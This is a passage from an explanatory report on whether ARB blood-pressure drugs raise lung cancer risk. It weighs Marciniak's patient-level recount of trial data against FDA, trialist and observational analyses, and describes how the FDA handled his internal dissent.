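One explanation is that only the combination is harmful. TRANSCEND is evidence against this, because its patients could not tolerate ACE inhibitors and the relative risk on telmisartan was still 1.71. Another explanation is that ramipril is about as harmful as telmisartan, so the two look equal when compared with each other and worse when combined. Sipahi cites evidence against this from a pooled analysis of long-term trials with more than 60,000 patients, in which ACE inhibitors had no effect on new cancers. But that analysis covered all cancers, so it could easily miss an effect on lung cancer. The trials were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

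### What the dates add

Trial-level totals record how many patients developed lung cancer but not when, which can bias a comparison if one group lives longer. A patient who dies of a heart attack in the first year cannot be diagnosed with lung cancer in the third. If ARBs prevented some early deaths, more patients taking them would survive long enough to develop cancer, and the totals would make the drugs look more dangerous than they are.

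An analyst who has the date of each diagnosis, death and last contact can instead compare the number of new diagnoses at each point in time with the number of patients still alive and under observation. A Kaplan-Meier curve shows the cumulative risk calculated this way. A Cox regression summarises the difference between two groups as a hazard ratio, which is like a relative risk but compares the rates of new cases among the people still at risk.

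Marciniak's hazard ratio for lung cancer was 1.27, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.46. Because this is so close to 1.24, differences in survival or length of follow-up probably do not explain his result. In the ten trials that had recorded smoking, the ratio was still 1.26 after adjusting for age, sex and smoking. Current smokers had about 11 times the risk of non-smokers, and ex-smokers about four times. Marciniak found no sign that ARBs multiplied the risk by a different amount in smokers, but the same percentage increase means many more additional cases among people whose risk is already high. After five years, the difference in lung cancer risk between current smokers with and without an ARB was about 1.1 percentage points.

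He also calculated a hazard ratio of 1.27, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.51, for death from any cause after a lung cancer diagnosis. Survival after diagnosis was similar in both groups, so the extra deaths came from the extra diagnoses. The ratio does not measure whether ARBs raise or lower the total number of deaths.

Marciniak also used the curves to estimate the absolute risk. After five years, about 1.5% of patients on ARBs and 1.1% of the others had developed lung cancer. That difference of 0.4 percentage points over five years is about 0.8 extra cases a year per 1,000 patients. The estimate is probably somewhat too high. He tested the difference between the curves trial by trial, but each curve appears to combine patients from all 11 trials, so ONTARGET again makes up a larger share of the ARB group than of the comparison group. The ratio of 1.5 to 1.1 is about 1.36, which is closer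 to the crude result than to the stratified one, although rounding could explain part of that. Applying his stratified estimates of a 24% to 27% increase to the 1.1% risk gives 0.5 to 0.6 extra cases a year per 1,000 patients.

The shape of the curves is also evidence. Tumours usually take years to grow large enough to detect, so a drug that promotes lung cancer should make little difference at first and more later. Marciniak's lung cancer curves began to separate at about nine months and kept moving apart for five years. Sarcomas, which are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue, were also more common on ARBs, but those curves separated immediately. Marciniak thought the sarcoma difference might be due to chance because it appeared too early for the drug to have caused it.

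The lung curves are suggestive but not conclusive. Nine months is quite early for an effect on tumour growth. Only about 13% of the patients were still being followed at five years, so the end of each curve is much less certain than the beginning.

The FDA had recognised the value of patient-level data from the start. According to Marciniak's summary of the file, Southworth proposed in a July 2010 plan to do a trial-level analysis first, and said that the agency might consider a patient-level one if the first confirmed the signal. Starting with the trial-level analysis would have saved a lot of work if it had been precise enough to give a clear answer about lung cancer.

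### What each interval rules out

The FDA's analysis was too imprecise to rule out an increase in lung cancer. Its interval for lung cancer ran from 0.89 to 1.29, so its data were compatible with 11% fewer lung cancers on ARBs, with no effect, and with the 24% increase that Marciniak later reported. The agency was correct to say that it had found no evidence of an association with lung cancer. But it also told the public that ARBs do not increase the risk of cancer, which its lung cancer data could not establish. According to Marciniak's summary of the file, its press release said that any concern "has been resolved by this analysis", which those data did not support either.

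The interval is also wide enough that the FDA could easily have missed a real effect. If ARBs raise the risk of lung cancer by 24%, an analysis with this precision would have had a nearly 40% chance of producing a statistically insignificant result.

The FDA's interval was wider than Marciniak's, which is odd because the FDA had almost twice as many patients. In a simple fixed-effect calculation like his, an interval as wide as the FDA's would correspond to about 450 lung cancers, but he counted 805 in a much smaller pool. That would be expected if the FDA's count had left out many cases, as he alleged, but there are other possible reasons. Some companies may not have supplied lung cancer totals for every trial, or the FDA may have used a random-effects model, which gives a wider interval when results differ between trials. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the unpublished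 counts for each trial.

The results for all cancers do not conflict either. Marciniak found a relative risk of 1.05 for solid cancers, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.11, and the FDA's interval was 0.92 to 1.06. An increase confined to lung cancer would raise the overall cancer risk by about 4%, which is within both intervals.

The ARB Trialists Collaboration's data are harder to reconcile with Marciniak's result. Sipahi later took lung cancer counts from its report and divided the trials by how much ARB their patients had taken. He found a relative risk of 1.21 in the high-exposure trials and 0.86 in the others. Weighting the two figures by precision gives a relative risk of about 1.01 across all the trials, with an interval of roughly 0.90 to 1.14. Taken at face value, that rules out an average increase of 24%.

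The Collaboration's 15 trials appear to include all of Marciniak's except RENAAL, which had only eight lung cancers. Most of the difference must therefore come from the trials he did not use, such as VALIANT and several large trials of lower doses, or from how each side counted cancers in the trials they shared. The Collaboration relied on cancers that investigators had reported as serious adverse events, the same method that had led the company to miss so many in LIFE.

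All four intervals include increases in lung cancer of 8% to 14%, so they are less contradictory than the conclusions people drew from them. But the analyses share too many patients to count as four separate pieces of evidence, and the intervals allow only for chance, not for miscounted cancers or a poor choice of trials.

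## Testing the dissenting result against the objections

A confidence interval accounts for chance only in a comparison planned in advance, and Marciniak's critics doubted that his was. They also questioned his choice of trials and suggested reasons why people on ARBs might develop more cancer even if the drugs were harmless. Some of these objections weaken his result considerably, but simple arithmetic refutes others.

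### The "fishing expedition"

Ellis Unger set out his main statistical objection in an email in September 2012, six months before Marciniak finished his review. He argued that pooling trials of tens of thousands of patients and checking enough drugs for enough harms will produce some statistically significant differences by chance. He called such analyses "fishing expeditions", which can suggest ideas but not confirm them. If Sipahi's group had reported every harm they could have examined in 2010, they might also have found one that ARBs seemed to prevent. Analyzing the same trials more carefully would not solve the problem, because the same chance difference would probably appear again.

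Marciniak reprinted the email in his review and replied that most drug safety concerns come from unplanned findings, such as the heart problems linked to the painkiller rofecoxib. He also denied fishing for a result, since he had noticed the lung cancers in LIFE in 2002. He conceded that LIFE gave him the idea and so might not be a fair test of it. Without LIFE, the relative risk was still 1.24, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.44 and a p-value of 0.005.

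A p-value that low is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't fully answer Unger's objection. If regulators checked 400 combinations of drug class and disease in which the drug had no effect, they could expect about two results this extreme, one suggesting harm and the other protection, and there are easily that many combinations to check. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether Marciniak had singled out lung cancer before anyone had pooled the trials.

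His evidence for this is incomplete. In 2002 he printed the LIFE figures without comment. The earliest written statement he produced of the idea is an email of 11 June 2010, in which he named losartan and "lung cancer if I remember correctly". He was replying to Southworth, who had just told him that Sipahi's paper was about to appear. The email suggests that he had noticed the LIFE cancers earlier, but he had not written down a hypothesis before Sipahi's group tested the later trials. Even without LIFE, about four-fifths of the weight in his analysis comes from trials that Sipahi's group had already used for its lung cancer result. The four trials he added are a cleaner test and point the same way, but they are too small to settle the matter.

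Marciniak's other results support his case better. He had taken three hypotheses from LIFE: that ARBs might cause lung cancer, cause prostate cancer and prevent blood cancers. He planned to test all three, the last two only in the five trials with little ACE-inhibitor use. In those trials, the relative risk was 1.23 for prostate cancer (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.60) and 0.69 for blood cancers (0.46 to 1.03), so neither result was statistically significant. When he used all 11 trials, both ratios were close to 1. His method evidently did not confirm everything he suspected. Multiplying the lung cancer p-value by three, a standard and rather strict correction for testing three hypotheses, raises it from 0.005 to 0.015.

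### The trials he left out

Marciniak excluded five of his 16 trials, with 29,832 patients between them. VALIANT had recorded cancers too poorly. IRMA 2, a small irbesartan trial, had complete follow-up for at most 85% of its patients, and its investigators stopped collecting adverse events between ten days and four weeks after a patient stopped taking the drug. Two olmesartan trials also did not meet his follow-up requirement. The FDA blacked out the name of the fifth trial, but it is probably NAVIGATOR, a valsartan trial of more than 9,000 patients in his reference list.

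Unger had warned Marciniak that even reasonable rules would be open to challenge, because he could know in advance how they would affect the result. Marciniak replied that this was why he had submitted his plan before doing the work. He added that he didn't know the trials' true results, since he doubted the existing counts. This is only partly convincing, because by then he had reviewed the official meta-analysis and knew something about the companies' cancer figures, even if he didn't trust them.

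The exclusions also affected the result. When he put back every excluded trial except VALIANT, the relative risk fell from 1.24 to 1.16. Those two results and their p-values imply that the four restored trials had a combined relative risk between 0.6 and 0.9. Rounding in the published figures prevents a closer estimate, but chance alone would not often produce such a large gap between the trials he kept and the ones he restored.

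Poor data cannot easily explain that gap, because counting errors that fall equally on both arms do not turn an increase into a decrease. Dose is a more plausible explanation, because all 11 trials in the main analysis tested the maximum approved dose, while some of the others used less. If a lower dose does less harm, the restored trials could have diluted a real effect, but this would not explain why they had fewer lung cancers on ARBs than in the comparison arms.

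Marciniak argued that the exclusions affected only the question of whether the whole class of drugs was to blame, because he had good data for candesartan, irbesartan, losartan and telmisartan either way. But for a reader who distrusts his exclusions, the relevant figure is 1.16, with a p-value of 0.026, and Unger's objection about luck applies much more strongly to that result. The same correction for testing three ideas raises the p-value to about 0.08, which is no longer statistically significant.

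Using only trials companies had submitted to the FDA could have introduced another bias. Marciniak thought a company worried about cancer would be less likely to submit a trial, so the missing trials would tend to look worse for ARBs. He doubted this had happened often, because companies mostly submitted trials to win approval for new uses, but there is no direct evidence either way.

### One person's count

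Marciniak's plan had recommended a second reader, but he did the work alone. He counted 497 lung cancers among patients taking ARBs. If a second physician had rejected an estimated 35 of these and none in the comparison arms, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. Rejecting about 95 under the same condition would have eliminated the increase.

Thirty-five is only 7% of the cases, so the result would not hold if many of his errors went in the same direction. But because of the blinding, his errors should have affected both groups. A second reader would probably have changed both totals and left the ratio about the same. This objection is also the easiest to resolve, because anyone with the same records could check a sample of his decisions.

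Working alone also limited what he could analyze. He had planned a secondary analysis that counted cancers only while patients were taking the drug or soon afterwards, but he said he lacked the resources to do it. His main result includes patients who stopped early, which probably makes the estimate too low if ARBs do cause lung cancer.

### Coughs, scans and longer lives

ACE inhibitors cause a cough that can lead to extra chest X-rays, and these can detect more lung cancers. In ONTARGET, where the comparison drug was an ACE inhibitor, this could have made telmisartan look safer than it was. In trials where patients in both arms took ACE inhibitors, the effect should have roughly cancelled out. In the five trials with little ACE-inhibitor use, the relative risk was higher, at 1.57. The extra X-rays could have hidden some harm from ARBs, but they cannot explain the increase that Marciniak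 found.

Survival after a lung cancer diagnosis was about equally poor with and without an ARB. If doctors had scanned patients on ARBs more often for some other reason, those patients would probably have lived longer after diagnosis, because extra scans tend to find tumours earlier.

ARBs could also raise the number of cancer diagnoses by keeping people alive longer, a problem called competing risks. Andrew Althouse, a clinical trial statistician at the University of Pittsburgh, raised this objection to Sipahi's 2022 paper and told The Hospitalist that an apparent excess of cancers could be "a mirage". Franz Messerli, a professor of medicine at the University of Bern, made a similar point.

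Patients who live longer have more time to develop lung cancer, but this effect is far too small to explain the dissenting result. Suppose that one in five comparison patients dies during a trial and that the deaths are spread evenly over its length. The average patient is then alive for 90% of the trial. If an ARB prevented a tenth of those deaths, the figure would be 91%, or about 1% more time. Even if every patient it saved was a smoker with three times the average risk of lung cancer, there would be only about 3% more cases. A drug that prevented every death would add just 11% more time.

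Marciniak's time-to-event analysis had already allowed for differences in survival, and the increase remained. Sipahi lacked the patient-level data for such an analysis, but he replied that ARBs had not lengthened survival in any of the high-exposure trials with extra cancers. Steven Nissen, who had called for a regulatory review in 2010, thought competing risks were "a bit of a stretch", since there was little evidence that ARBs prolong life more than other blood-pressure drugs. Messerli himself said that ARBs and ACE inhibitors had prevented deaths about equally well. If so, longer survival cannot explain any extra cancers in trials that compared the two.

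### The numbers from PARADIGM-HF

In December 2014 Marciniak applied his method to a new trial. PARADIGM-HF compared Entresto, a combination of valsartan and a new drug called sacubitril, with the ACE inhibitor enalapril in about 8,400 people with heart failure. The researchers stopped it early, after a median of 27 months, because Entresto was working better. Marciniak's 2014 review gives these counts:

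| Cancer | Entresto (4,209 patients) | Enalapril (4,233 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 27 | 22 |
| All solid cancers, except brain tumours and non-melanoma skin cancers | 122 | 118 |
| Blood cancers | 10 | 10 |
| Brain tumours, including benign ones | 6 | 7 |
| Skin cancers other than melanoma | 11 | 29 |

The relative risk of lung cancer is (27 / 4,209) ÷ (22 / 4,233), or 1.23. Because the cancers were so rare, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm depends almost entirely on the two counts and is roughly √(1/27 + 1/22), or 0.29. Dividing and multiplying 1.23 by e^(1.96 × 0.29), about 1.75, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.2.

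PARADIGM-HF is therefore compatible with anything from 30% fewer lung cancers on Entresto to more than twice as many. Marciniak calculated that a trial would need over 150,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. He admitted that the difference would not be worrying by itself, but thought it mattered that the estimate matched his earlier one. When he added PARADIGM-HF to his 11 trials, the pooled result stayed at 1.24. This is very little extra evidence, because the new trial had only 6% of the weight, so almost any plausible result would have left the average about the same.

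Norman Stockbridge, the division director, saw "no cancer finding here of the least concern". He was right that five extra lung cancers are no cause for alarm, but the same interval makes them poor evidence of safety. He also noticed that Marciniak had treated 27 lung cancers against 22 as meaningful while dismissing a much larger difference in skin cancer, 11 against 29, that favoured Entresto. If the drug had no effect on skin cancer, a split that uneven would occur about six times in a thousand. Marciniak's p-value for lung cancer with LIFE excluded was about the same.

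Marciniak dismissed the skin cancers because he had seen many similar differences that later trials of the same drug did not confirm. He wanted the result repeated before anyone believed it. Unger could have said the same about lung cancer. Marciniak's best defence is that 10 of his 11 trials had a lung cancer ratio above 1, so the excess did not come from a single trial. Most of those ratios were very imprecise, however.

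The choice of categories also affects which drug looks worse. McDowell, who reviewed the trial's safety data for the FDA, searched for all terms for malignancy and found them in 138 patients on Entresto and 163 on enalapril. Her total favours Entresto, probably in large part because of the skin cancers, while Marciniak's count of solid cancers slightly favours enalapril. Both counts may be incomplete. The protocol did not require investigators to keep recording non-heart problems such as cancer in patients who had stopped attending visits, and about 18% of the Entresto patients had stopped the drug.

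Competing risks did affect PARADIGM-HF. Deaths from any cause fell from 19.8% on enalapril to 17.0% on Entresto, so the Entresto patients had slightly more time to develop cancer. That would account for less than one of the 27 lung cancers. For every thousand patients, Entresto was associated with 28 fewer deaths and about one more lung cancer, which is why Marciniak did not oppose the drug for heart failure. He wanted the label to mention the cancer risk, mainly so that smokers could take it into account.

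### Patients in ordinary care

Observational studies follow people whose doctors chose their drugs, so they can include far more cancer cases than the trials did. In *Long-Term Use of Angiotensin Receptor Blockers and the Risk of Cancer*, Azoulay, Assimes and colleagues (2012) used the medical records of 1,165,781 British patients who had received blood-pressure drugs. They matched each of the 10,240 patients who developed lung cancer with up to ten others of the same age and sex who had been observed for the same length of time. They then compared which drugs the two groups had taken, ignoring any started in the year before the diagnosis because those were started too late to have caused the cancer.

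People who had taken an ARB had almost the same rate of lung cancer as people who had taken only diuretics or beta-blockers, which are older blood-pressure drugs. The adjusted ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.09. If the comparison was fair, this result rules out a 24% increase among these patients.

There are reasons to doubt that it was fair. In the same study, ACE inhibitors had a ratio of 1.13 for lung cancer and calcium channel blockers, another common class, had 1.19. Both increases were statistically significant. Either those drugs raise the risk of lung cancer, or the people who took them differed in ways the researchers had not fully adjusted for. The researchers knew whether patients had ever smoked, for example, but did not adjust for how heavily. Coughs and extra scans might explain the ACE-inhibitor result, but calcium channel blockers don't usually cause a cough.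 If hidden differences could create a false increase of 13% to 19% for other drugs, they could also hide a similar increase for ARBs.

Short treatment is another limitation. About a third of the ARB users among the matched patients had taken the drugs for a year and a half or less, so the overall ratio could miss a risk that develops slowly. Azoulay and colleagues examined longer use only for lung, bowel, breast and prostate cancer combined. The ratio was 0.98 for more than three and a half years of ARB use, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04.

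One of the researchers worked for Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes telmisartan. On the other side, Sipahi disclosed lecture fees from Boehringer Ingelheim, Novartis and other drug companies. Neither connection helps much in judging whose figures are right.

Azoulay and colleagues reported that, of four earlier observational studies, one found less cancer among ARB users, two found no difference and one found more. The later meta-analysis that reported less lung cancer among ARB users adds to the evidence against Marciniak's finding, but pooling observational studies cannot remove a bias they share.

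### Sipahi's dose-response analysis

If ARBs cause cancer, people who take more of them should have a higher risk. Sipahi tested this in 2022 using the ARB Trialists Collaboration's published totals. For each of the 15 trials, he estimated how much of the drug an average patient had taken:

Cumulative exposure = (average daily dose ÷ recommended high dose) × years of follow-up × share of the treatment actually taken

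Patients in LIFE took an average of 82 mg of losartan a day, or 82% of the 100 mg high dose. The trial lasted 4.8 years and adherence was 82%, so their exposure was equivalent to about 3.2 years at the high dose (0.82 × 4.8 × 0.82). In VALIANT, patients who took valsartan with an ACE inhibitor had the equivalent of only 0.6 years.

Sipahi then used meta-regression, which fits a line through the trials' results to show how the relative risk changes with exposure. For lung cancer, the slope was 0.16 (interval 0.05 to 0.27, p = 0.003). The slope is on a logarithmic scale, so each extra year at the high dose multiplies the relative risk by about 1.17. The relative risk was 1.21 (interval 1.02 to 1.44) in trials with more than 2.5 years of exposure and 0.86 (interval 0.73 to 1.01) in the others.

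He argued that this explained why earlier analyses had disagreed, because some had included many low-exposure trials, which diluted the measured harm. Marciniak told The Hospitalist that he found the dose response "extremely compelling". Messerli called the paper a "rambling, cherrypicking-based condemnation of ARBs".

The apparent protection at low exposure is a serious problem for Sipahi's explanation. A harmful drug taken briefly or in small doses should have a relative risk close to 1. Including such trials would bring the average down towards 1, but it would not explain why the low-exposure trials had a ratio of 0.86. For all cancers together, their ratio was 0.94, which was significantly below 1 in one of his two models. Extending his lung cancer line back to zero exposure gives a relative risk of roughly 0.7, but a drug cannot protect patients who never take it. Part of the slope must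 therefore come from chance, from how investigators reported cancers, or from other differences between the trials.

One such difference is the drug tested. The four valsartan trials, with about 44,000 patients, all had less than 1.8 years of exposure, while the two trials with the highest exposure, ONTARGET and TRANSCEND, both tested telmisartan. The line could therefore partly reflect a difference between the two drugs. Sipahi checked that no single trial was responsible for the slope, but removing one trial at a time always leaves ONTARGET or TRANSCEND in the analysis.

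George Bakris, a professor at the University of Chicago, objected that Sipahi couldn't rule out age and smoking. Within each trial, random assignment should have spread smokers evenly between the arms, so smoking is unlikely to explain why the ARB arm of a high-exposure trial had more cancer. But nobody assigned patients at random to a high-exposure or a low-exposure trial. The slope depends on comparing trials, so it has much the same weakness as an observational study.

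Sipahi's choice of cut-offs probably makes little difference. He used three years for all cancers and 2.5 years for lung cancer, and his methods section mentions neither. Only one trial, ACTIVE-I, falls between the two. Marciniak's relative risk for what is probably the same trial was 1.22, close to the high-exposure average, so moving the trial would hardly change that average. The slope doesn't use a cut-off.

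A more revealing check is to sort Marciniak's recounted cases by Sipahi's exposure figures. This is possible for 10 of the 11 trials if the blacked-out trial is ACTIVE-I. The exception is RENAAL, which had only eight lung cancers.

| Cumulative exposure | Sipahi's lung cancer result | Same cut-off, Marciniak's cases |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 years | 1.21 (1.02 to 1.44) | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.49) |
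| 2.5 years or less | 0.86 (0.73 to 1.01) | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.54) |

The high-exposure results agree, as expected, since they come largely from the same patients. But in Marciniak's data, the ratio is almost as high in the low-exposure trials. The dose response that he found compelling barely appears in his recount, although his low-exposure estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real difference. Most of Sipahi's slope must come either from trials that Marciniak did not use or from the way the Collaboration counted cases.

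Sipahi estimated one extra lung cancer for every 464 people who took a high dose for 4.6 years, or about 0.5 extra cases per 1,000 people a year. That is close to the rate Marciniak's stratified result implies. Sipahi's projection of 430,000 extra lung cancers worldwide is much less reliable, because it assumes that all 200 million users take the highest dose for 4.6 years.

### The contamination recalls

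In 2018 regulators found NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people, in some batches of valsartan. Manufacturers recalled these batches, and later recalled batches of losartan and irbesartan that contained related chemicals. In 2021 they recalled more batches of all three drugs because of azido compounds, another group of impurities.

These recalls are not evidence that Marciniak was right. He asked whether the drugs themselves raise the risk of cancer, by blocking the angiotensin receptor or through some other property. Contamination is a manufacturing fault, which patients can avoid by switching to clean tablets of the same drug. Sipahi acknowledges that nobody knows whether the tablets in the trials contained these impurities.

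The estimated risk from contamination is also too small to explain the trial results. The FDA calculated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of affected valsartan every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. Sipahi's figure for the drugs themselves is one extra cancer for every 120 people treated at the high dose for 4.7 years. Telmisartan, which contributed more than half of the weight in Marciniak's analysis, is not among the drugs Sipahi lists as recalled.

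### Where the medical question stands

An increase in lung cancer much larger than 24% now looks unlikely, but a smaller increase, or none, remains possible. The trials with the longest and heaviest use of ARBs do show more lung cancer. But the estimate shrinks when the excluded trials are added back, the Collaboration's 15 trials show almost no average increase, and the largest observational comparison considered here found none. The laboratory evidence that FDA scientists reviewed in 2010 was also inconclusive, with some of it suggesting that ARBs promote tumours and some suggesting that they suppress them.

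The FDA and the British notice *Angiotensin II receptor antagonists* gave the official answers on the drug class in 2011. When The Hospitalist asked about Sipahi's new paper in March 2022, an FDA spokesperson replied that the agency generally does not comment on specific studies.

Several people who disagreed about the paper agreed that patient-level data were missing. Althouse said that firm conclusions would require such data. Nissen thought regulators should analyse the records they already had, and Marciniak wanted the FDA to release them. With those records, two readers could classify the cancers in both the trials Marciniak used and those he left out, and compare patients by how much of the drug each had taken. The records might still be inadequate for trials such as VALIANT, where investigators never recorded some of the cancers.

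## Filing a dissent at the FDA and having it decided

The FDA's rules protected Marciniak's right to put a disagreement in writing, but did not entitle him to working time to investigate it or a say in the outcome. His managers ruled on the cancer question in September 2012, April 2013 and the summer of 2015, and Stockbridge and Unger took part each time.

### Opening an analysis

Marciniak's division began the official inquiry in July 2010 by opening a "tracked safety issue", a formal case file on a suspected harm from a marketed drug. Southworth led the team, and statisticians from another FDA division pooled the trials. Marciniak sent Southworth his notes on the LIFE cancers but did not run the analysis.

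He returned to the subject in his May 2012 review of losartan, where he recommended a patient-level analysis. He filed the review under the drug's original application. He could evidently raise the question on his own initiative, but the division director assigned the work, so he was not free to spend weeks answering it.

Marciniak's plan allowed two to three days of an experienced reviewer's time for each trial. All 31 trials in the official analysis would therefore take 62 to 93 days, and Stockbridge's figure of 90 days was near the top of that range. But the FDA had full data for only 16 of the trials, so the part Marciniak could start at once would take 32 to 48 days. Stockbridge wrote on 4 August 2012 that the project was not worth the effort. Marciniak replied on 10 August that the project was part of his job, and on 20 August Stockbridge told him it was not.

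Unger wrote later the same day that he assumed the division was short of work, or that Marciniak would be doing this "mostly after hours". He also thought that an internal policy might require senior officials to approve the plan first. The next day he looked up the policy and told Marciniak that it did not really apply, because it covered applications for new drugs. Marciniak answered on 31 August that his managers had "already wasted more effort than that" on the official meta-analysis. He then did the recount without their support.

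### Putting the disagreement on record

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, governs the file behind every significant FDA decision. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the file must contain the recommendations of individual employees and "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Anyone working on a matter may add a signed memorandum of their own views, and anyone who worked on it in the past may do the same if this does not delay other assignments. Once the author has signed a document, nobody may alter or remove it, and the author can correct it only by filing a new one. An employee's memo kept outside the file has "no status or effect".

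The drug centre, the part of the FDA that includes Marciniak's division, had a similar policy. The FDA (1996) told the centre's staff to treat a scientific review as "a reviewer's own work". Congress made that principle law for drug applications in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. One of its provisions, 21 USC 355(l), bars both managers and the reviewer from changing a scientific review once it is final. A manager who disagrees must say so in a separate document.

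Marciniak used these rights heavily. In late 2014 he compiled an overview of 24 key documents in the dispute, ten of which he had written. His managers wanted their objections on record too. In September 2012 Unger tried to attach his "fishing expeditions" comments to Stockbridge's memo on the case, but the records system rejected them, apparently because they were too long. He emailed them to about a dozen colleagues and said he would file them within a day or two.

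The regulation also tells authors to avoid "intemperate remarks" and "undocumented charges", and Marciniak tested that limit. He filed his plan together with the email in which he called the official analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed". In the overview he predicted that the FDA's reliance on that analysis would be "extremely embarrassing to FDA management" if anyone looked into it. The rule against removing documents also covered these passages, so his managers could not remove them. He had a specific complaint about counting that anyone with the records could check, but his insults probably hurt his case by making the complaint easier to dismiss as a personal quarrel.

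### Who decides

The drug centre's current rules for handling disagreement are in FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), which revises a policy that took effect in September 2010. The official with authority over a question decides it, but must consult the relevant specialists and write a memo explaining the decision and how he or she considered any differences of opinion. The aim is "alignment", meaning that everyone involved supports the decision, even if some disagree with it. An employee who cannot support the decision may submit a "dispute statement" to the official one level above the decision-maker, and then to the next, up to the director of the centre. The rules forbid retaliation.

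The FDA's *Documenting Differing Professional Opinions and Dispute Resolution* (2004) set up a pilot procedure, with short deadlines, for disagreements that could significantly affect public health. Since January 2009, an agency-wide guide (FDA, 2009) has also let staff appeal beyond their own centre once they have a written decision from its director. A board of ombudsmen and science officials, chaired by the agency's chief scientist, checks whether the centre followed its own procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the dissenter a chance to speak at every level. The board reports to the FDA commissioner, who can send the case back to the centre.

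According to one sentence in the guide, the commissioner makes a final decision "about the issue under dispute", but the detailed list of the commissioner's duties covers only the questions that the board examines. A dissenter who had received a full hearing and lost would therefore probably lose again, even if he was right about the science. Marciniak's one good argument would have been that the official analysis had never used the patient records and so had not considered all the relevant evidence.

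Appeals are particularly awkward for someone whose case rests on a recount. *Equal Voice* requires the dissenter to confirm that the appeal contains no new information, and it counts a new analysis of old data as new information. Anything new has to go back to the original decision-maker. The 2025 wording came long after Marciniak's case, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal agency review of decisions* contains a similar rule for the whole agency. The rule is sensible because officials higher up should judge the evidence that the first official saw. Here, though, it would return a recount of the cancers to the people who had accepted the original count.

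That is roughly what happened, whether or not anyone invoked the rule. Stockbridge and Unger closed the case in September 2012. Marciniak signed his recount on 7 March 2013. In a supplement that month, he asked for a public advisory meeting and an analysis of every large ARB trial, including those for which the FDA did not yet have the raw data. In April Southworth, Stockbridge and Unger signed a joint memo leaving the case closed, and Unger also wrote his own memo. Southworth, one of the three officials judging the recount, had led the original inquiry that it criticised.

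Marciniak objected that they were not senior enough. The FDA had told the public in 2011 that ARBs were safe, and such an announcement needed clearance from the director of the drug centre, so he thought a decision to stand by it should be made at least as high up. His managers could reply that they were keeping an existing conclusion, not issuing a new one. But Marciniak does not seem to have raised this objection through the formal process. His overview lists no dispute statement and no ruling from the centre's director, without which the agency's board could not take the case. He wrote to senior officials instead, and he argued in the overview that someone outside the FDA should review the matter.

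### How the dissent became public

The 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the documents behind a drug's approval, including a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. This requirement does not cover reviews of drugs already on the market. Marciniak filed his 2013 review under the tracked safety issue, number 935, rather than under an application, so the requirement did not apply to it.

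That changed with Entresto, a new heart-failure drug. Novartis completed its application on 17 December 2014, and 12 days later Marciniak filed a review of it, although he was not on the review team. He explained that he had more experience than his colleagues with cancer findings and data quality in large trials. He attached his 2012 plan, his 2013 review and the overview of the dispute, and the FDA put all of them in the public file when it approved the drug in July 2015. They were hard to find there, because a doctor looking for the evidence on ARBs and cancer would have had to open Entresto's medical reviews, which begin with a memo about Alzheimer's disease by Buracchio and Hawver, from the FDA's neurology division, and their colleagues.

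Marciniak did not attach the three memos in which his managers explained their decisions of 2012 and 2013. Readers of the file therefore see the managers' case mainly through the emails that he reprinted and through his own summaries, which are not always fair. For example, his overview quotes Stockbridge's praise for the plan but leaves out the next paragraph, in which Stockbridge refused to support the work. (The full email is elsewhere in the same file.)

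The managers' published response to Marciniak's Entresto review was brief. The team leader, Aliza Thompson, left the review out of her summary memo. Stockbridge pointed this out in his own memo of 22 June 2015 and gave the review one paragraph. He noted that Marciniak "was not part of the review team", agreed with him that the data flaws in PARADIGM-HF, the Entresto trial, were not serious enough to justify rejecting the trial, and found no cancer result in it "of the least concern". He did not discuss the 11 older trials or the 24% increase.

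Unger signed the approval on 7 July. The list of materials at the front of his 29-page memo includes more than 20 reviewers and officials, but not Marciniak. Unger had evidently still considered Marciniak's review, because FDA's *Regulatory Project Manager Overview* (2015) records that he disagreed with its assessment of cancer. The overview gives no reasons.

Other people also disagreed about Entresto, and the overview says more about how the FDA settled those arguments.

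| Question | Disagreement | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both ingredients contribute to the benefit? | John Lawrence, the team's statistician, opposed approving the combination because the trial could not show this | Thompson answered that the drug had reduced deaths compared with an active treatment, and that a trial to separate the ingredients would be unethical | Approval |
| Should Novartis have to study angioedema, a dangerous swelling that was more common in Black patients? | The clinical reviewers wanted a study, but Stockbridge thought that the risk was already well known | Unger sided with the reviewers | Study required |
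| Should Novartis have to study possible effects on memory and thinking? | The division was generally against it | Unger shared its worries but concluded that the risk met the legal test | Study required |
| Does the drug raise the risk of lung cancer? | Marciniak wanted a warning on the label and a public advisory meeting | Stockbridge and Unger disagreed | No advisory meeting |

Unger was willing to overrule Stockbridge, and Lawrence received a reasoned answer even though he lost. Both successful requests involved questions that the FDA had assigned the team to examine. Marciniak was outside the team and was reopening a question that his managers considered settled. They may also have found his evidence weaker, so the comparison does not prove that being outside the team decided the outcome.

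### The managers' case

Stockbridge and Unger had good reasons to be careful with staff time. Drug companies pay fees to have their applications reviewed, and the FDA works to target dates. The target date for Entresto was 17 August 2015, and Stockbridge thanked the team for finishing its reviews well ahead of schedule. A reviewer who spends two months on an old question has less time for new drugs, and a late decision on a drug that prevents deaths also does harm. However, in its version of the Wall Street Journal story, Fox News put American sales of ARBs in 2012 at $7.6 billion and asked whether the agency was neglecting the safety of older bestsellers.

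The argument about time was much stronger in August 2012 than after March 2013, when Marciniak had finished. A second reader then needed only to check his classifications, which should have taken less time than the two to three days per trial he had allowed for the whole evaluation. His overview lists no such check. Other FDA staff wrote two more reviews, in May and July 2013, but both covered animal experiments. Marciniak also disputed these, and complained that the second gave wrong counts of lung cancers in some of the rodents.

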